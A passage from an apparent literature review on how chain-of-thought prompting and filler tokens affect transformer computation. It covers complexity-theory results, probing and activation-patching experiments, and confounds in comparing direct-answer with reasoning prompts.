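*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a second theorem, about arithmetic expressions that combine n numbers modulo a prime. Theorem 3.1 states that for any fixed number of layers, and any width that grows only polynomially with n, there is some length n at which no such transformer can evaluate every expression directly. The proof translates true-or-false formulas into arithmetic expressions with the same result. Evaluating those formulas is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, so a transformer that could do the arithmetic directly would put all of NC¹ inside TC⁰. The theorem therefore assumes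 that TC⁰ does not contain all of NC¹, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. If it writes out the steps, a transformer of constant size can evaluate expressions of any length.

Short chains add much less. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer that stores its numbers with limited precision and writes only about log n tokens still can't solve problems outside AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, confirms that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain inside TC⁰.

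These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them or that a particular model uses the numbers it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also assumes a slight change to the usual design and an idealised form of attention, the operation by which one position draws information from others. Feng and colleagues' theorem guarantees a solution for every length, but trained models can fall well short of that. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) notes that the models Feng and colleagues trained to write out their steps handled expressions with up to 18 numbers after training on up to 15.

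The theorems also do not prove that any GSM8K problem requires written intermediate steps. They concern inputs that grow without limit, while GSM8K problems take at most eight steps. A network with dozens of layers may well be able to compute two sums in one pass. The depth argument explains how a written value could help on such problems, but experiments are needed to show whether the model can solve them without it.

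*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) looks for this depth limit in the scores of actual models. On benchmarks it classes as shallow, the models did well without a chain, as the theory would predict, though the paper acknowledges that other factors may have raised those scores. Less convincingly, it compares ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, to parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones, which certain simplified transformers provably can't solve. The models scored high on ARC without a chain and gained nothing from one, which is hard to reconcile with a task they can't solve.

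### Keeping the steps but hiding their results

An experiment on codes comes closer to separating the format of a chain of thought from its contents. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked models to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". An ordinary chain decodes one letter per line, so the first line turns f into s.

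GPT-4 scored zero on most of the 25 possible cipher shifts with a direct-answer prompt, but averaged 32% with a chain-of-thought prompt. Prabhakar and colleagues then had it write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. It still wrote a numbered line for each encoded letter, but the decoded letters appeared only in the final word. Accuracy fell to about the level of the direct-answer prompt.

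They also tested errors in the demonstration. In one version, random letters replaced the correct results, so f became w and g became a, but the final answer was still "stay". In another, the instructions described a shift of 13 while the worked example used 14. GPT-4 did about as well as with a correct demonstration.

So GPT-4 could learn the procedure from an example with wrong letters, but it couldn't carry out the procedure without writing letters of its own. The earlier experiments on word problems didn't separate the effect of the values shown to the model from the effect of the values it writes. Prabhakar and colleagues tested both with the same model and task. The two tests don't match exactly, because the demonstration had wrong letters and the model's own chain had none. The study didn't test whether GPT-4 would follow wrong letters placed in its own chain.

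The depth argument doesn't fully explain the result either. Each of the seven letters in a test word can be decoded without the previous one, so the task doesn't require a long sequence of dependent steps. But each test word had two tokens, one of three letters and one of four, so GPT-4 had to decode several letters in a single pass to answer directly. In a chain, it could decode them one at a time and then copy them. Writing results can apparently help even when no step builds on an earlier one.

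However, the written letters didn't determine the answer. For common words with a shift of 13, GPT-4 gave the right answer 70 times out of 100, and 55 of those answers followed a chain with at least one wrong letter. For example, it might decode S, T, A, Z and then write "STAY". Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's tendency to produce real words and partly to memorization, since a shift of 13 is especially common on the internet. Both factors help much less with nonsense words and a shift of 4, where only 1 of 79 faulty chains led to a right answer. Even the correct chains led to a right answer only 7 times out of 21, because the model often changed letters it had already decoded correctly.

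### Is the masked text simply too strange?

A chain full of asterisks removes the letters, but it also looks unlike the text a model normally processes. GPT-4 might have failed because of this odd format. Prabhakar and colleagues report guesses such as "encryption", "Javascript" and "Instagram", which appear to come from the general topic of codes. These guesses are consistent with the format disrupting the task, but a model that was following the task without any letters to work with might also produce them.

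Prabhakar and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a second prompt. They showed GPT-4 the whole example with the letters visible, then repeated it with asterisks and told the model to keep thinking of the correct letter each time. Accuracy was again close to that of direct answers. Misunderstanding the asterisks is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the text was still unusual. The same doubt applies to Ye and colleagues' demonstrations with blank equations, which did not tell the model what the blanks meant.

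Better evidence comes from tests that hide the intermediate values without producing strange text. Wei and colleagues ran one such test by putting the chain of thought after the answer, which reads naturally because people often state an answer and then explain it. This removed the gain completely. The test's weakness is that it removes everything that normally comes before the answer, not only the values.

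Prabhakar and colleagues point to later work in which models learned to use filler tokens when trained to do so. The asterisk result therefore shows what a June 2023 version of GPT-4 could do from a prompt, but doesn't establish what every transformer could learn.

### Watching the values appear

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, examined the internals of nine models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Yi and Mistral families as they solved small arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle is A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; what is A? The demonstrations taught the models to write out every step, so a chain includes C = 3, then B = 2 + 3 and B = 5, then A = 1 + 5 and A = 6.

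To find out when a model had computed each value, they used linear probes. A probe is a very simple classifier, here a single linear function, that tries to read a digit from the network's internal state. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every position, layer and variable on 10,000 puzzles, and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no sums with the first set. They counted a value as readable once a probe identified it more than 90% of the time. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

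| Value | Sums needed | Best probe before the chain | Best probe during the chain | First readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% | At C = 3 |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% | At B = 5 |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% | At A = 6 |

Each value became readable to the probes just before the model wrote it. Before the chain began, the probes could barely detect the final answer. Their accuracy at that point was exactly 18.1% for several models, which suggests that they were only predicting the most common digit. When a puzzle included a sum that the answer didn't require, the result of that sum never became readable.

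A value can be present in a network without affecting what the network does, so Kudo and colleagues also tested for causal effects using activation patching. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on a shorter puzzle, A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, and on a second puzzle with different numbers. They inserted some of the internal states from the second run at the matching positions in the first, then measured how often the output changed to the second puzzle's number.

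Replacing states in the question had little effect on the final answer, while replacing states in the chain often changed it. When the model was about to write the 5 in A = 1 + 5, replacing states from the step B = 5 could change that digit, but replacing states from the earlier step B = 2 + 3 could not, although those states contained everything needed to recompute it. The model apparently used the stored result instead of redoing the sum, as the arithmetic view predicts.

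Kudo and colleagues changed only the models' internal states at the positions of the written numbers and left the text the same. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar text, but it doesn't test what happens when a chain contains B = 6 instead of B = 5. The states may also carry information besides the value. And three demonstrations with exactly the same structure preceded each puzzle, so the prompt strongly favored following the pattern.

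Even on these puzzles, writing intermediate results was not always necessary. When Kudo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B demonstrations of the shorter puzzle with only the final answer, it still solved 77.8%, so it could usually do both sums in one pass. When the demonstrations also included the intermediate result, in the form "B = 5, A = 6", it solved 99.5%, so writing one more digit removed nearly all of the remaining errors. The probe results show that when the model expects to write a chain, it delays the calculation until it reaches that step, but it may have been able to do the calculation earlier.

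### Making a plan and carrying it out

Kudo and colleagues' puzzles need almost no planning, but in a word problem, a chain could help mainly by getting the model to work out which calculations to do. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate this benefit from the benefit of doing the calculations in writing.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" compiled 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers from 110 published papers. Chains raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average was 56.8 with a chain and 56.1 without. The paper's own tests of 14 models showed a similar pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam covering many school and university subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's response. If any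 well-organised layout were enough, chains should have helped with other kinds of questions too.

For the main experiment, they had models turn each GSM8K question into a short Python program before solving it. A program for Leah's problem might define the total as 32 + 42 and the remainder as the total minus 35. Such a plan names every quantity and puts the steps in order, but it contains neither 74 nor 39. Sprague and colleagues then compared three ways of finishing the problem:

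- The model read its plan and gave the answer immediately.
- The model worked through the plan in writing, recording intermediate results.
- A Python interpreter ran the plan.

They compared these with direct answers and ordinary chains, and included two sets of logic problems and a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. For many models and datasets, a plan followed by an immediate answer didn't produce most of the gain. Accuracy rose much more when the model also worked through the steps in writing, especially in mathematics. The interpreter did best in most cases, even though they counted any mathematics program that failed to run as a wrong answer.

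This is strong evidence against the idea that chains help only by organising a problem. It also counts against a simple version of the extra-token view, because a written program puts many tokens between the question and the answer. But the comparison isn't perfectly matched, because working through the plan adds still more tokens, and models may find it harder to continue from a program than from ordinary sentences. Sprague and colleagues note that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation.

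The interpreter's success shows that models make mistakes when they execute a plan, but not that most failed chains contain a wrong sum. Wei and colleagues had earlier used a calculator to correct the equations in finished chains, passing each corrected result on to the equations after it. This raised LaMDA's score on GSM8K from 14.3% to 17.8%, and PaLM 540B's only from 56.9% to 58.6%. Once PaLM had divided a problem into small written sums, it got nearly all of them right. It therefore probably had difficulty with direct answers because it had to combine several operations before writing anything down, rather than because it couldn't add or multiply.

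## The view that extra tokens add computation whatever they say

Writing sums out one at a time also puts many extra tokens between the question and the answer. On the extra-token view, those tokens would help regardless of their content. Researchers test this with filler tokens unrelated to the task, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50.

### How a dot can do any work

The network computes internal states even at the position of a dot, which looks empty to a reader, and these states may represent a number that later positions can use.

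A model might be asked, "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" If ten dots follow the question, the network can retrieve 74 at one position and 6 at another, then add them at the answer position. The two retrievals don't depend on each other, so they can happen in the same layers. The addition needs both results, so it has to happen in a higher layer. Extra dots therefore let the network do more work in parallel, but they don't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence.

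*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, a class that also contains every problem they can solve without extra tokens. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) likewise concludes that such tokens add parallel width but no serial steps. Filler can therefore help a transformer solve more of the problems in TC⁰, while a long enough chain of thought can let it solve problems outside TC⁰, if the usual conjectures hold. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), padded transformers still match circuit classes such as TC⁰ when the type of attention and the width of the network change.

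### Early tests on large models

Wei and colleagues' dots didn't help LaMDA, but their rows of dots were only as long as an equation. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested much longer rows in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They replaced a 175-billion-parameter assistant model's chains with "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains the model had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight multiple-choice tasks, and on two it fell slightly as the rows got longer.

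This is good evidence against the extra-token view for that model, but it comes mainly from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems on which ordinary chains raised accuracy by 15 points. They added less than 5 points on six other tasks and lowered accuracy on the remaining one, so those tasks left little or no gain to explain.

### Training small models to use dots

A model might fail to use dots because no transformer can, or because its training didn't teach it how. To find out which, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (*Let's Think Dot by Dot*, 2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on two artificial tasks.

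The first task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of short digit strings and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. A model with dots can compute the sums of all the pairs in parallel, one pair at each dot, then check in the next layer whether a third string brings any of these sums to zero.

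When each string had three digits, the model learned the task on lists of six strings with or without dots. On lists of twelve, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them, even though the version without dots trained for five times as many passes through the data. To test whether the model used the dots in its computation, Pfau and colleagues froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original dots.

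In the second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs in a list that add up to zero, but it sees the list with every digit shifted. Only the last token of the question identifies the shift, so the model can't start matching pairs as it reads. In the chain-of-thought version, the model repeats each shifted number and writes the original next to it. In the filler version, it writes a dot in place of the original. The two versions have nearly the same layout and length, but only the first contains the recovered numbers.

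| Text before the answer | Accuracy on 2SUM-Transform |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| Shifted numbers and dots | 93.6% |
| Shifted numbers and originals | 95.1% |

These figures come from the best of five training runs for each kind of data. The filler kept 91% of the gain, so the written values added only 1.5 points. However, the filler has some content, because it repeats the question's numbers after the model has seen the shift, which lets the network process them again.

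On a similar task, decoding the ciphers used by Prabhakar and colleagues, GPT-4 lost almost all of the gain from chain of thought when it wrote asterisks instead of the decoded letters. Much of the difference is probably because the small transformer was trained on millions of examples, while GPT-4 had only a prompt.

### When filler should help, and what it takes to learn

Pfau and colleagues describe the problems that suit filler in terms of quantifier depth. A quantifier is a phrase such as "there is an item" or "for every item", and the depth is how many are nested inside one another. 3SUM has a depth of three, because its condition is that there is a first string, a second and a third that add up to zero. Attention compares positions in pairs, so a single pass suits conditions on two items but may not suit conditions on three or more. Filler can then provide a separate position for each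 combination. In general, n items and a depth of k require up to nᵏ filler tokens. The claim that a transformer can't solve such problems without filler is a conjecture, which the experiments supported but did not prove.

The small model learned to use the dots only under special conditions. Half of its training examples had dots, and the other half had chains that listed the pair sums in a fixed order, so that each sum could be computed independently. When it trained on dots alone, its accuracy on lists of fourteen stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. When later steps in the chains depended on earlier results, the model failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Most human-written solutions, including the one for Leah's chocolates, have steps that depend on earlier results.

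They therefore thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They also expected whole-number addition to be too simple for filler to help a large model. Later training methods have made special tokens useful on more ordinary tasks. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, trained models to write short sequences of invented symbols and matched the performance of ordinary chains with up to 11.6 times fewer tokens. The symbols vary with the question, though, so they can carry information that a fixed row of dots can't.

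### Large open models that use filler without special training

The prediction about addition did not hold up. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights that had not been specifically trained to use filler. Each prompt included an instruction to answer immediately and five demonstrations with the same filler between question and answer. The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

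| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

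The systems of equations are the closest to GSM8K, because every number comes from the prompt and each step depends on the one before. In the example, the model has to get from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and then 129, while ignoring variables the question doesn't need. Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version with smaller numbers, so its scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek V3's. Both models improved by a statistically significant amount on this task with every length of filler.

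With counting filler, 135 of 1,500 two-fact addition questions changed from wrong to right, which Brauer and colleagues report as 9% of examples, with a McNemar p-value of about 0.0005. That p-value implies that roughly 85 questions changed from right to wrong. The net gain is therefore about three percentage points rather than nine, though it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on one-fact addition. Scrambling the counting or alphabet sequences lowered accuracy by about ten points, though they still helped. So the content of filler matters somewhat, even when it is unrelated to the question. Gains grew with the length of the filler, then levelled off and eventually shrank. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the model uses filler for computation, since a left-to-right model can't work on a question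 that comes later in the text.

Not every large model benefits. Qwen 3 480B improved from 43% to 47% on letter positions but didn't improve on addition. Kimi K2.5, which had extra training to reason in writing, rose from 31% to 46% on systems of equations with filler when the experimenters prevented it from reasoning in writing. It also benefited when it wrote the filler itself, scoring 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25, compared with 28.7% without filler. Counting may have helped more because a number can take more tokens than a dot. Brauer and colleagues cite reports by Ryan Greenblatt that several recent commercial models also benefit. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, went from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

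### Reading numbers out of dots

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the models computed at the dots. It feeds the internal state from a middle layer into the network's output step, skipping the layers in between, to produce a ranking of possible output tokens. Unlike the probes of Kudo and colleagues, the logit lens needs no training, so it can't learn the answers from examples.

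When DeepSeek V3 did two-fact addition with ten dots as filler, the first atomic number was readable at the start of the filler and the second further along. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, it had usually retrieved both numbers, but the sum was missing. The sum was among the two highest-ranked numbers in the filler region for 22% of the questions it answered correctly and 2% of those it answered wrongly. Filler may have helped so little here because it gives the model more room to retrieve facts, and the model was failing at adding them.

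On systems of equations, the middle value, such as 79 in the example, was among the five highest-ranked numbers in the readout for 95% of the correctly answered questions. When the researchers scored each question against the readout from a different question, the figure was about 1%.

To find out whether the model uses these numbers, Brauer and colleagues applied a form of activation patching, as Kudo and colleagues had. They ran pairs of one-fact questions that had the same number to add but different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. A transformer's key-value cache stores the information from each position that later positions can read through attention. The researchers copied the cache entries for the dots from one question, the donor, into the run for the other, and changed nothing else.

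With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might write next, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. On systems of equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th, and the copied dots changed 35% of answers. Only 6% became the donor's answer, so the copying more often disrupted the calculation than replaced it. This may be partly because the model could still read the original question.

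A more precise version of the test used two-fact addition with 50 dots. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all 53 positions in the filler region. Copying the other 41 had little effect. The model evidently used the numbers stored at particular dots.

### Filler compared with written steps

Brauer and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V3 systems of equations with no filler, 25 dots or written steps, and compared the token positions and layers where intermediate values appear. Without filler, all the values appear at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the final answer near the top. With dots, the values appear in the same order from lower to higher layers, but are spread across the dots. With written steps, each value appears just before the model writes it.

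The filler computation therefore looks more like the model's ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like an unwritten step-by-step derivation. The theory predicts this, although the comparison is a visual summary of 500 questions per condition on one task. The arithmetic and extra-token views also overlap here, since DeepSeek V3 computed 79 on the way to 129, as the arithmetic view says, without having to write it down.

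The theory doesn't predict that this task would gain the most. Its steps depend on one another, and filler can't add serial steps. However, DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, which may be plenty for four small operations. Perhaps the harder part was finding the right variables among the irrelevant ones, and extra positions helped with that.

The comparison concerns the layout of the computation and doesn't measure how many more questions the model solves with written steps. For accuracy, the best-matched figures are Pfau and colleagues' 93.6% and 95.1%, from a small model trained for the purpose. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested filler on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code, and concluded that it can't match ordinary chains.

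### Does filler only change how the model reads the prompt?

Filler might also help even if the model doesn't use it to work on the question. Extra tokens change the distance between the question and the answer and take some attention away from the rest of the prompt, and either effect could improve an answer by accident.

There is evidence that extra tokens can help without doing any computation on the question. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put rows of slashes before the question, so the model couldn't use them to process it. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 0.3 to 2.6 points in six models. The slashes slightly shifted the activity in the first layer, and the researchers got similar gains by shifting that activity directly, with no added tokens.

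Baherwani and colleagues tested this more directly by having the open model Qwen3-235B multiply four-digit numbers without demonstrations. It solved 57.3% of the problems without filler and 60.9% with counting filler. They then blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. Accuracy was 60.7%, so nearly all of this small gain remained even though the model could no longer use the filler positions to compute anything about the problem.

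The effect of filler in their experiments depended heavily on its type, and the types that did the most harm without demonstrations tended to help most with five or ten. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell from 90.6% to zero when the filler was a list of animals, because it started writing long responses instead of a number. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), blank spaces, dashes and similar tokens raised smaller models' accuracy on general-knowledge and science questions by up to 12 points, again depending on the token and the model. Such large differences would be unlikely if only the extra computation mattered.

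Brauer and colleagues argue that their demonstrations can't explain their results, since every condition had the same number of demonstrations but the gain varied with the type, length and position of the filler. This rules out an effect of the demonstrations alone, but not a change in how the model processes the prompt, which could also depend on the filler's type, length and position. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is better evidence because the effect that Shi and colleagues found should have appeared there.

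The cache transplants are the strongest reply. When the researchers copied the dots from another question, their number, type and position stayed the same, and so did any general effect of having dots. Yet the model's preferences moved towards the other question's answer. The dots must therefore hold information about the particular question, and the model must use it. The transplants don't measure how much of the 30-point gain on systems of equations depends on this information. Blocking DeepSeek V3's dots from reading the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did with Qwen3-235B, would estimate this directly.

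## Whether direct-answer and reasoning prompts can be matched

The three views all try to explain the gap between a model's scores on direct-answer and reasoning prompts. The size of the gap also depends on details of the two prompts that have nothing to do with reasoning. An experimenter can match most of these details, but even a perfectly matched pair measures only the effect of the chain as a whole, so telling the views apart requires further controls.

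### What the raw gap mixes together

A reasoning prompt lets the model write out steps, and experimenters usually allow it a longer response too. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) limited direct answers to 50 tokens and reasoning responses to 512. If a model works through the problem despite being instructed to answer directly, the shorter limit may cut it off before it reaches an answer.

The required answer format can greatly affect accuracy. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave Olmo-3-7B-Instruct addition problems with numbers of two, four and six digits. Accuracy was 85.9% when the model wrote its answers normally and 56.9% when it had to write the digits from right to left, although column addition produces them in that order. At an earlier training stage, the same model's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 22.7%. Dalton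 tested the two formats on different random problems, but sampling is unlikely to explain differences this large. If only one of two prompts requires an unfamiliar format, the accuracy gap between them will include the effect of that format.

Extraction is the step in which a script finds the answer in the response. Suppose the script takes the last number, and the model ends its solution to Leah's problem with "They have 39 left of the original 74". The script will record 74 and mark a correct solution wrong. This can't happen with a response of just "39", so the error lowers only the reasoning prompt's score.

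Two published scores for the same model suggest that such details can matter a lot. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 40% of GSM8K problems when it wrote out its steps. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports 88.7% for the same version of the model. The first paper used only 50 questions, but chance can't explain a difference of 49 points. Truncated responses, faulty answer extraction or some other part of the set-up probably lowered its score.

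Finally, the two prompts need the same solved examples. If only the reasoning prompt has them, the model also learns from them what kind of task to expect and how to phrase the answer. Wei and colleagues avoided this by removing only the chains of thought from the examples in the direct-answer prompt.

### Leah's problem in two pairs of prompts

The table shows two ways to compare direct answers and reasoning on Leah's problem. The well-matched pair uses the problem about Jason's lollipops as its demonstration, this time with a correct chain.

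| | Badly matched, direct | Badly matched, reasoning | Well matched, direct | Well matched, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | None | Eight problems with steps | Jason's problem, "The answer is 8" | Jason's problem, "20 − 12 = 8. The answer is 8" |
| Instruction | "Give only a number" | "Let's think step by step" | "Write no steps. Finish with 'The answer is X'" | "Write the steps first. Finish with 'The answer is X'" |
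| Output limit | 50 tokens | 512 tokens | 512 tokens | 512 tokens |
| What the script scores | First number | Last number | Number in the answer line | Number in the answer line |

Every row could contribute to the gap in the badly matched pair, whereas the well-matched prompts differ only in whether they ask for and demonstrate steps. One small asymmetry remains, because "Write no steps" is a prohibition and could affect the model in other ways. Leaving it out would be worse, since many models write steps unless the prompt forbids them.

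### Fixing only the format doesn't stop the reasoning

An instruction that specifies only the format of the answer might seem a natural control for the format view. Yeom and colleagues included one among three instructions for LLaDA-8B, the diffusion model described earlier:

- The direct-answer instruction asked for only "The answer is X", and forbade reasoning, explanation and intermediate steps.
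- The format-only instruction told the model to finish its response with "The answer is X".
- The explicit instruction put "Let's think step by step" in front of the format-only wording.

LLaDA-8B fills in 512 blank positions, and the decoding method determines which of them it may fill at each stage. Unrestricted decoding allows any position. Gated decoding allows only the 16 positions starting at the leftmost blank, and block decoding completes 32 positions at a time from left to right. These are the accuracies on 247 GSM8K questions:

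| Instruction | Unrestricted | Gated | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Format only | 77.7% | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| Explicit step-by-step | 72.9% | 87.4% | 85.4% |

The format-only instruction raised accuracy by 32 to 39 points over direct answers. Nearly all of the format-only responses contained reasoning, so this gain should not be credited to format. The last two rows therefore compare two reasoning prompts, and the experiment has no condition with the layout of a chain of thought but without its content.

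Adding "Let's think step by step" made no statistically significant difference under any of the three decoding methods. On the remaining 1,069 test questions, however, it lowered accuracy by 2.6 points under unrestricted decoding (90% interval 0.8 to 4.4) and made almost no difference under gated decoding.

The loss may come from the order in which the model fills in its response. With the added sentence, the share of unrestricted responses in which the model filled in the answer before most of the reasoning rose from 15.9% to 24.5%. When the instruction was format-only, gated decoding, which largely prevents this, corrected 59.5% of the errors in such responses and 16.4% of the other errors. Yeom and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the order caused the errors, since they observed the order but did not assign it.

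This effect of the added sentence may be specific to diffusion models, since left-to-right models can't settle an answer before writing the text above it. But left-to-right models also reason without being asked. Singh and colleagues gave one such model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSM8K questions and told it only that it was a helpful assistant. It solved 38%, compared with 40% when they requested steps and 20% when they demanded a one-line answer. All three scores may be too low, as noted above, but the unprompted score is clearly closer to the score with requested steps.

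Unrequested steps could also explain why some published gaps are so small. Aali and colleagues report that the same version of Qwen3-4B solved 84.1% of GSM8K problems without a request for reasoning and 88.7% with one. It seems unlikely that a model with 4 billion parameters solved 84% without writing out any steps. Vera found that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters solved only 11 to 19% when told to give just the number. Many of Qwen3-4B's responses to the direct prompt probably contained worked solutions, so the 4.6-point gap is a poor measure of how much a chain of thought adds.

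### The same demonstrations with and without steps

Aali and colleagues also ran a better-matched comparison on MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical value. They compared three prompts without reasoning steps to three with them, and they describe the instructions and demonstrations as the same in both groups. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without steps and 21.7% with them. GPT-4o, a much larger model, averaged 19.9% and 26.8%.

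The match isn't quite exact, because one of the prompts without steps was the standard prompt from HELM, a public benchmarking framework, while all three prompts with steps used a template from DSPy, a program for building prompts. For Qwen3 4B, switching from the HELM prompt to the DSPy template raised accuracy from 4.7% to 11.5% without a request for reasoning. Asking for reasoning within the template raised it further, to 20.8%. Someone comparing only the first and last scores would attribute 16.1 points to chain-of-thought, although 6.8 of them came with the template. For GPT-4o, the template lowered accuracy from 18.8% to 15.7%, and the request for reasoning raised it to 26.6%.

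The comparison within the template is cleaner, and the chain still adds 9 to 11 points there. This is good evidence that the written steps help beyond the layout. But on this task they can also help a model choose a formula or find the right values in the notes, so the gain doesn't necessarily come from the arithmetic.

### Off-topic text of similar length

Asking the model to write at length about something other than the solution could show whether length alone is enough to improve accuracy. Vera tested this "babble" condition alongside direct answers and ordinary chains of thought, using three models and 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. The table gives accuracy for direct answers and then for chains of thought.

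| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.0% → 50.0% | 68.0% → 66.5% | 6.5% → 13.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0% → 79.5% | 55.0% → 45.0% | 29.0% → 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.5% → 41.5% | 81.0% → 52.0% | 23.0% → 63.5% |

For GSM8K, the babble prompt asked for about 100 words of loosely related thoughts about numbers, told the model not to solve the problem, and never asked for an answer. Any correct number in the response would appear by accident or against the instruction, so the condition can't show whether extra text helps on GSM8K.

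The multiple-choice versions did ask for a letter at the end. But the printed templates for both babble and chain of thought end with "Final answer:", which encourages the model to choose a letter before writing anything else. This could explain some of the losses on ARC-Challenge. Vera suggests other reasons, including responses without a single clear choice and reasoning that leads the model to a wrong answer.

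Vera describes babble as only a partial control, and it would remain one even with better prompts. Off-topic prose gives the model something else to work on, unlike filler tokens such as dots, and thoughts about numbers could introduce distracting values. A fairer version would use a topic without numbers, match the length of the model's ordinary chain for each question, and end with the same answer line. If accuracy then stayed near the direct-answer level, length alone would be unlikely to explain the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. If accuracy fell below that level, the cause might only be distraction from the other topic.

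### The same prompts at different stages of training

The gap also depends on how a model learned to use written steps. Dalton gave the same 384 addition problems to three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The first was trained on example responses, the second also on preferences between responses, and the third also through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each version answered every problem twice, once with only the answer and once after free step-by-step reasoning.

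| Latest training stage | Problems compared | Answer only | With steps | Right only with steps | Right only without steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example responses | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | 58 | 39 |
| Preferences | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | 32 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | 32 | 14 |

Only the last version gained significantly from writing steps (p = 0.034 after a correction for testing three versions). When Dalton compared the first and last versions on the same 290 problems, their gains of 2.4 and 6.2 points did not differ significantly (p = 0.255). These results therefore do not establish that reinforcement learning taught the model to make better use of its chains.

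The first and last versions' answer-only scores are also hard to compare because they cover different sets of problems. Dalton kept a problem only if the model finished both responses within 2,048 tokens, and the last version often failed to stop on six-digit sums. That removed 93 of its 384 problems, including about half of those with six digits, and the removed problems were harder than average. On the 290 problems kept for both versions, the first version's answer-only score rises from 79.1% to 86.6%, almost the same as the last version's 86.9%.

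Counting unfinished responses as wrong could reverse the result for the last version. Writing steps gave it a net gain of 18 problems (32 minus 14). If its reasoning never finished on most of the 93 removed problems, 19 correct direct answers among them would put direct answering ahead. The reported percentages imply that the first version answered about 52 of those 93 problems correctly without steps. The 6.2-point gain therefore applies when the reasoning finishes, as Dalton states clearly, and isn't a fair estimate of what a user would gain from the prompt.

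### Models trained to reason

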